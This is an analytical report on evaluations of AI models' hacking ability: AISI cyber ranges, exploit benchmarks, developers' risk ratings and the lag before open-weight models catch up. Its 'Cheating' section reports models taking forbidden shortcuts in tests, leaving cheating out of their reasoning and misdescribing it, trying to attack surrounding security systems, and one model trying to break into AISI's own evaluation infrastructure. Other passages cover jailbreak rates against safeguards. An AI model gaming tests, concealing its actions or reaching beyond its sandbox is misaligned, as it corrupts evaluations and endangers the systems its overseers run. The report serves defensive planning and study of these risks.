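*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. It also reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while gentic.news reports 2 of 10. This discrepancy matters little with so few runs.

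The rise from 3 successes to 6 is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. The two versions of Mythos Preview had nine successes in twenty runs between them. If they were equally capable, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had finished that range before the newer version did.

These ranges had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. Models faced no consequences for actions likely to set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

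### How AISI built and ran Zero Energy

AISI intended Zero Energy to be a harder target. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, helped review the design.

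The network has three separately administered parts, one each for the company's general business, systems management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections: single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on the machines. Many real companies lack some of these.

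The most important change was that AISI planted no route through the network. In its earlier ranges, the designers had deliberately left a weak path, so a success showed that a model could find and follow it. In Zero Energy, a model had to find weaknesses that the designers and expert reviewers had not planted.

Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. Its goal was to gain administrator control of the research part, and it received no further guidance. AISI tested three OpenAI models:

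- GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.
- GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The median was 42.6 hours and $429.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives both the record and the medians, and the medians are the better guide to what an attacker should expect. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that people spent five months building the network. Some coverage compared the five hours with those five months, but the comparison doesn't show how quickly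 human attackers could get through the network.

AISI's cost estimate of $168 presumably reflects a discount for text that the model reads repeatedly. Without that discount, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 73.1 million tokens would cost at least $585 at the public price of $8 per million tokens sent to the model. Even that is little compared with what a company pays a human specialist to test a network for two days.

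Defenders can also use the median of 15.4 hours to roughly estimate how long they would have to react. A run of that length that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday, and a company whose staff read security alerts only during office hours would learn of it on Monday.

AISI also reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems they met, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. If this behaviour carries over to real networks, defences that recognise known tools and attack patterns will catch less than they do now.

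### What twelve successes in twelve runs support

A perfect record does not mean that a model always succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is p^12. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were below 78%, it would produce 12 successes in a row less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% lower bound. The same reasoning, extended to runs that include failures, gives a bound for each of the results above:

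| Model and range | Successes | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 | 4% or 9% |
| Mythos Preview (April) on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) on Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78% |

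GPT-6 Astra's bound leaves out one of its twelve runs, which was interrupted. Leaving it out seems right, because the fault had nothing to do with the model. If AISI had counted the run as a failure, the bound would be 66%, ten percentage points lower. Because one run can make that much difference, it is worth checking how many runs a tester left out and why.

A success rate of 78% rather than 100% makes little difference to an attacker. If a failed run costs about as much as a successful one, the lower rate raises the expected cost of a success from $168 to about $215. A defender would gain little from knowing the rate more exactly.

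A more serious limitation of the bound is that all 12 runs took place on the same network. The runs show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy under AISI's conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about the share of similar networks it could break into, because AISI tested only one. Even if Zero Energy were chosen at random from all networks with comparable defences, one success on one network would give a lower bound of only 5% for that share. To estimate the share more precisely, AISI would need to test more networks rather than do more runs on Zero Energy.

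### From Zero Energy to a real company

Some test conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack, and others made it harder. The table lists the limits that AISI acknowledges and their likely effects.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking | Overstates what a customer of the public model could do |
| Automated protection ran, but no security team watched and no person or AI responded | Easier than a monitored network |
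| A configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended | Easier than starting from outside |
| A Windows feature that helps to protect credentials was off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier than a network that uses it |
| The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later | Easier than a fully patched network |
| The network was small and had no cloud systems | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
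| There were no real users and no clutter of old systems | Probably harder, since users make mistakes and old systems are often weak |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
| No person guided the models, and better tools or a larger budget might have helped | Harder than for a skilled, well-funded attacker |
| The goal was narrow | No evidence on avoiding detection, keeping access or causing damage |

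AISI also cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It has not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the result does not show that OpenAI's models are better at hacking than Anthropic's or Google's.

The configuration mistake has the largest effect on how the results should be interpreted. AISI had intended the models to break into outward-facing machines first, but the mistake let them reach protected internal services from the start, though without credentials. The test therefore resembled an exercise in assumed compromise. It is strong evidence about what a model can do once an attacker is inside the network, but much weaker evidence about whether the model could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

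The mistake also weakens the claim that the network had no easy route, since the designers left an opening by accident. This made the experiment less controlled but probably no less realistic, because real administrators leave such openings too, and a team of specialists left this one after months of work and an expert review.

The missing security team matters almost as much. Alarms had no consequences in the range, so the models did not need to avoid setting them off. A model that had to stay unnoticed might need to work more slowly or avoid some of its most effective actions, and a security team that noticed it in time could cut it off. Nobody knows how much either effect would have lowered the success rate.

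AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' ability in this range, because more effort by the testers could only have revealed more of it. But the success rate against real companies could be much lower than the 78% bound, because defenders would be at work and the models would have no accidental head start.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* draws a cautious conclusion about real networks. The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Networks are most at risk if they fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government scheme of basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but detection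 helps only if they respond in time. It also warns against reading the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

That reading seems fair. The step from Zero Energy to a worse-protected network is fairly short, especially as Mythos Preview had already beaten a weakly defended range in April. The step to a well-protected network monitored by people is much longer, and AISI has published no range result for one. The NCSC judged the change large enough to issue new advice on exposure and patching.

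### When a model may already know the answers

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the score and gives contamination as a reason to distrust it. A test is contaminated when its answers, or material very close to them, were in the model's training data. Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of a flaw after the software's maker has fixed it, and AI developers train their models on large parts of the web. A model can therefore score well by remembering an exploit that it could not have worked out.

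To reduce this risk, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to the consultancy noze's reading of OpenAI's launch figures, Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

Memory may explain only part of the 61-point gap. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI may also have scored the two versions differently, since it describes the results on the new one as rates of running arbitrary code, which is a demanding standard. The sample of 20 flaws is also small, so the margin of error on a score of 39% could be as large as 21 percentage points in either direction.

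An older model could help to separate these explanations. If its training ended before either set of flaws became public, it cannot have memorised any of the answers. If its score fell about as much as Astra's from the old set to the new one, that would suggest that the new set is harder, while a much smaller fall would point to contamination in Astra's result.

In the newer test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. Nobody could have published the answers to those, so contamination cannot explain everything Astra did in the test. OpenAI says it is reporting both flaws to the software's maintainers.

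Which score matters to a defender depends on the age of the software. A company that installs patches within weeks is mostly at risk from recent flaws, so the 39% is more relevant. The 100% is more relevant to a company whose machines have gone unpatched for years, because an exploit the model remembered is as useful to an attacker as one it reasoned out.

A score of 100% also leaves no room to measure improvement, even without contamination. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze, so that benchmark can still measure progress.

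### Limits that remain on current software

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, examined GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. The company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, or 38%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
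|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's successes included finding new flaws in a widely used database system and in a modern, up-to-date mobile device. But it failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges, solved none at the Elite level, and had no success against fully hardened targets.

The table also shows that the difficulty labels are unreliable. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. Experts seem to rate a task by how difficult people find it, and models have different strengths from people. The gap between Hard and Elite may therefore be smaller or larger than the labels suggest, and a planner should not assume that it will take several more generations of models to close it.

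A score of zero also means little without the number of tasks attempted. If a model fails all five of five independent tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as 45%. If it fails all fifty of fifty, the limit is about 6%.

Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets seems to conflict with other results. In expert-led assessments, OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. AISI describes Zero Energy as a more secure network with many standard protections. The three organisations don't share a definition of "hardened", so a reader has to check which protections were on in each test. Irregular, for example, also reports a successful exploit against a common browser, but its testers had switched off a layer of protection that ordinary users have, so the exploit alone would not fully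 compromise a normal installation.

Another difference is whether testers count the average success rate or the tasks that a model solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If a model has success rate p and makes k independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

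1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The 89% figure is more relevant when attackers can try repeatedly without consequences, for instance while developing an exploit on their own computers. Inside a network with alert defenders, the one-in-five rate matters more, because a failed attempt may give the attacker away.

Irregular also ran 22 smaller tasks. Astra averaged 100% in both simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94% and 85%. On evasion tasks, however, Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra also solved the Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, but that range had nobody to evade. The ability to take over a network therefore seems to have grown quickly, while the ability to stay unnoticed hardly changed. There were few evasion tasks, and GPT-6.2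 Astra was not part of the comparison, but the result gives some support to the NCSC's view that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

### Cheating

A test score is valid only if the model solved the task it was set. AISI looked for rule-breaking by five models in its capture-the-flag tests and found it in all of them, although nobody had prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model did so:

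| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that flagged the runs may have missed some. It uses "cheating" for any shortcut or forbidden action, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks training methods have a large influence.

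Cheating can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model passes 50% of its runs and cheats in 12.6% of all runs. If every cheating run counted as a pass, the model passed honestly in only 37.4% of its runs. The true effect is probably smaller, since some attempts to cheat fail and some of the cheating runs would have passed anyway. But the possible error of 12.6 points is far larger than the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on expert puzzles.

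Testers have to check what the model actually did, because neither its own account nor its written reasoning reliably reveals cheating. When asked, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, the reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action. Checking a range run of 73 million tokens takes much more work than checking a short puzzle.

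Cheating may also be most common on the hardest tasks, where a score would be most informative. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, including some that may have been impossible, and gave the models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, more than four times its rate in AISI's study. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but cheating can improve a model's score more when the model cannot solve a task honestly. A sudden success on a task that every earlier model had failed therefore deserves a closer look than another success on an easy one.

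GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts in OpenAI's test. This is mildly reassuring about the Zero Energy results, since the Astra models produced them. But the evidence comes from the models' own developer, and the test included only certain kinds of temptation.

A faulty test can put other systems at risk as well as distort the score. During a task that a set-up error had made unsolvable, one model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure and triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt might have worked against a less secure system. Anyone who tests a model's hacking ability needs to protect the surrounding systems as carefully as the test itself.

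### Questions to ask of a published result

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and were its safeguards on? A later version with the same name may perform very differently.
2. How many runs did they make, on how many different targets, and how many runs did they discard?
3. Is the score an average, a best run, or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once?
4. Did somebody plant the weakness, or did the model have to find one that nobody had intended?
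5. Where did the model start, and what access did it have?
6. Was anyone watching for the attack and able to stop it?
7. Did the answers become public before the model's training ended?
8. How did the testers look for cheating, and did they remove the affected runs from the score?

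## Reading a developer's own risk rating

Many developers decide whether a new model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards by comparing its test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they defined in advance. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity. It released the model to the public two days later. Planners had to decide whether a rating that did not stop the release should change anything in their own organisations.

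### How OpenAI turns scores into a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the thresholds and covers only abilities that could lead to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that closes one hospital for a month is far below that level, so a model well below every threshold can still be a serious problem for a hospital.

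The process has four steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best tools available. A test may have an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a level.
2. If the results leave doubt, OpenAI's experts or outside companies carry out slower and more expensive tests.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
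4. The same group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

A test score alone does not determine the risk rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives indicative thresholds for several biology tests. The threshold for one test, on finding errors in laboratory procedures, is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 human experts. Astra scored 48.4%. The card's text gives no such figures for the cyber tests, so outsiders cannot calculate how close earlier models came to Critical or how far past it Astra is.

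### High, Critical and their nearest equivalents

Under OpenAI's ratings, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in practice. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.

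A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new way of attacking hardened targets and carry out the attack from start to finish.

These conditions pose different problems for a defender. A model that meets only the first would endanger software that millions of organisations use, even if it were poor at running a break-in. A model that meets only the second might find few new flaws in major products but could still take over a well-run network. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra met, though its summary closely follows the first.

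A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has no threshold for hacking. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its four thresholds cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy a California law, which does cover hacking and sorts models into tiers.

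In practice, Anthropic controls hacking mainly by the type of request. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it classifies cyber requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign, and its safeguards respond differently to each. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the generally available models block most cyber work. A customer can therefore learn what an Anthropic model will refuse, but the main policy has no label that would mark the model as equal to Astra.

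Google DeepMind and eight other developers in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set capability thresholds. Google DeepMind calls all of its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, so "critical" doesn't indicate a top level as it does at OpenAI. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This seems closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical, because the model doesn't have to be able to attack hardened targets or work without human help.

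Companies also use different kinds of evidence. METR notes that, unlike most developers, xAI and the smaller company Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a fixed score more easily than OpenAI's overall judgement, but contamination or cheating can distort the score.

### Astra from August to September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI tightened security around the model at once, paused work that did not meet the new requirements, and promised to involve government agencies and AI safety organisations in testing. Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to start on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without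 waiting for a formal rating.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. By 1 September, the company had run more tests and judged that Astra met the threshold.

The strongest published evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

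Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Sandbox Bench, a new internal test that uses software similar to some of OpenAI's own. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI gave less weight to Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench because of possible contamination.

The public release followed on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for a broad launch. It limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to add vetted defenders later. The release therefore did not contradict the rating, which describes what Astra can do without safeguards and does not measure how well they work.

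### Does the evidence meet the definition?

The first condition for Critical contains several words that OpenAI has to interpret. The table compares them with the published evidence.

| Wording | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| "many" systems | A browser, an operating system and several targets in other tests | Only two of the targets were the subject of full expert-led tests |
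| "hardened" | The public version of the browser and a hardened configuration of the operating system | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets |
| "all severity levels" | Some of the flaws gave control of the whole machine | OpenAI has withheld the details |
| "without human intervention" | The experts gave no ideas or directions | They did tell Astra to adapt its first browser exploit |

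Irregular's result is weaker evidence against the rating than it first appears, because the hardest category of its test, Elite, contained only seven challenges. Astra's true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 35%.

A strict reader could still have argued that two major products are not "many" and left Astra at High. I think OpenAI interpreted its definition cautiously, which is what a planner would want from an early warning. Its short public version is also looser than the full definition, because it refers to "many well-protected systems" without requiring that the systems be critical or that the exploits cover all severity levels. The full definition is therefore the better basis for planning, though OpenAI may apply it loosely.

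### The rating as a planning signal

A developer's rating is worth taking seriously mainly because it draws on evidence that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI can test a model months before release, remove its refusals and examine exploits that target unpatched flaws. It cannot publish much of this evidence without helping attackers. The first warning about Astra also came almost four months before AISI published its Zero Energy results, so a planner who waited for an outside test would have lost that time.

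OpenAI had a conflict of interest in rating Astra, because it wrote the threshold, graded its own model and earns money from releasing it. This does not seem to have lowered the rating. Critical status delayed parts of the model's development and restricted what customers could do with it, and OpenAI reports that the stricter security for its research came at "great cost". Being the first company to announce such a powerful model may have been good publicity, but a borderline High rating would have made the launch easier.

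Self-grading is a bigger problem for OpenAI's decision that its safeguards were good enough. That decision allowed OpenAI to start selling Astra, but the public has seen only a summary of the internal report behind it. OpenAI also had to decide quickly what counted as adequate safeguards. The 2025 framework had standards for High models but none for Critical ones, and it required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until such standards existed. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

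OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra that month but continued other work under stricter controls. This may not have broken the rule, because the formal rating came only on 1 September, when OpenAI also judged the new safeguards sufficient. But OpenAI also chose the date of the rating, which mattered a great deal.

Developers can also change their own rules. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two thresholds that the company has revised since its previous report.

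Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it stopped promising to keep its own models' risk at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic replies that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about these limits is better than commitments that a company won't keep. That seems right as a matter of policy, but it gives planners less to rely on. A threshold reflects what a developer intends to do now, so planners need to check the document's date each time they use it.

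Outsiders can check parts of a rating. Irregular tested Astra's abilities before release, and four private companies tried to get round its safeguards but found no method both broad and effective enough to meet OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. AISI's later results are some evidence that Astra meets the second condition, because it took over a hardened network when given only a goal. However, the models started with access to the internal network and nobody tried to stop them, so the results are not conclusive.

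None of these testers could overrule OpenAI. California's law requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, which makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly. Anthropic's policy provides for independent reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and can publish their criticism. It requires an outside review when a risk report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. A model that was exceptionally good at hacking but had not crossed that threshold would not trigger a review automatically. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review at other times, though that review may be private.

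### When a model receives the top rating

It seems best to act when a developer first states that a top rating "cannot be ruled out". A false alarm does little harm if it brings forward only cheap measures that were worthwhile anyway. In Astra's case, the first statement came 27 days before the public release, and the formal rating came two days before. Even 27 days is too short to design a response from scratch, so an organisation could decide in advance which measures to bring forward, who can approve them, and which suppliers to contact.

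The planner then needs to separate the model's ability from what the public product allows. If the safeguards work, most customers will not get the ability described in the rating. But the rating shows that the ability exists, and neither a rival developer nor a thief with a copy of the weights has to keep OpenAI's restrictions. The ability is therefore the better guide for a measure that takes a year to put in place, while the restrictions matter more for the next few weeks.

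An organisation that uses the model also has to prepare for interruptions. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review a flagged action, while a task running through the company's programming interface will stop. A hospital that uses Astra to process urgent referrals would need a backup method.

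The protection also varies by interface. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions covers most uses of Astra with tools, but for some requests it can send an alert and cannot pause the work. The monitor can also miss harmful actions or catch them too late. The organisation should therefore find out which interface its software uses and keep its own limits on what the agent can reach.

### When there is no rating

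A missing risk rating often means only that nobody has assigned one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company, but no level in Anthropic's main safety policy would have recorded this. METR's list of nine developers with capability thresholds includes none of the Chinese companies that publish many of the leading open-weight models. For those models, independent tests are a better guide to risk than the absence of a developer's rating.

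Developers sometimes signal concern without using a rating. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. A planner could treat such an announcement much like OpenAI's warning of 7 August.

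A model below the top level, Critical, can still do serious damage. None of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July had a Critical rating, since the first model to receive one, Astra, was not involved. The models were running with their production safeguards off, and OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

The rating also doesn't show how much models improve after they reach the top level. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, at well under half the cost, but OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical to reflect such a gain. For models at that level, a planner has to follow the measured times, costs and success rates instead.

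## Estimating when attackers will have the same capability

GPT-6.2 Astra had its safeguards switched off when it took over the Zero Energy network, and a criminal group cannot buy that version. To estimate when a real network will face this threat, a planner has to work out how long an ability takes to pass from a laboratory to attackers. The table lists four routes it can take. A hosted model runs on a company's own servers, and customers use it over the internet.

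| Route | Delay after a closed model's release | Main obstacle for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted model | None | Refusals, monitoring and account bans |
| An equivalent open-weight model | About 4 to 7 months on recent measurements | Waiting for a developer to publish one |
| A state's own programme | Unknown, possibly none | Chips, data and skilled staff |
| A stolen model | None, and the theft may even come before release | The developer's security |

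The only published measurement of the delay is for attackers who use open-weight models. A government with AI developers on its territory may be able to use their models before release. It can also run open-weight models on its own computers, where no developer sees the requests, and have skilled staff make up for a model's weaknesses. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. An organisation that expects to be a target of such a state should plan as if there will be no delay.

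Forecasters can't use trends in AI progress to predict when someone will steal a model's weights, because that depends on how well one company protects them.

### Misuse of hosted models

Attackers can try to use a hosted model from the day of its release, but how much it helps them depends on its safeguards. OpenAI tests its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model give help that its developer has forbidden. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.

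The 91.5% is a rate per request, so the share of attackers who fail could be different. OpenAI also chose the requests, and real attackers will write their own. But refusals are only one layer of protection. Separate programs screen the traffic for signs of misuse, and OpenAI looks for abuse afterwards and acts against the people responsible. It also applies a stricter version of the model's rules to accounts it considers higher-risk. An attack on a whole network needs a long series of requests, which gives these other layers many chances to catch it.

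Testers have nevertheless got past the safeguards of leading hosted models, so some misuse is likely from the first day.

Safeguards on the leading open-weight models are much weaker. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but independent testers have found much the same with other open-weight models. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the safety non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

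For most criminals, the date that matters is probably when an open-weight model with the same capability is released, because users can train any refusals out of it.

### AISI's July 2026 measurement

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put it at 4 to 7 months for hacking. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

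AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking at the time. It first gave them 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing compiled programs and breaking weak cryptography. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. It did so at all four difficulty levels, although only eight tasks were at the expert level. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

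AISI then ran the models on its cyber ranges. On the 32-step range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

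Both ends of the 4-to-7-month range come from GLM-5.2, which lagged by four months on isolated skills and seven on a whole attack, so the range is not a margin of error around a single number. A company worried about new exploits for its web server could reasonably use four months, and one worried about an intruder taking over its network could use seven. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. The estimate also applies only to the best open-weight model, since V4-Pro's result shows that a typical one is further behind.

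AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. It also warned that the lag could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the much larger jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Measurements since July

Several later tests can be used to check AISI's estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, used an index of cyber ability. The newest result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

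| Tester | Open-weight model | Performed about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), at building exploits | About 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), on three new ranges | About 5 months |

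The lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights. It would be about four months if measured to October, when customers could first use the hosted version. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while the open models have become more capable.

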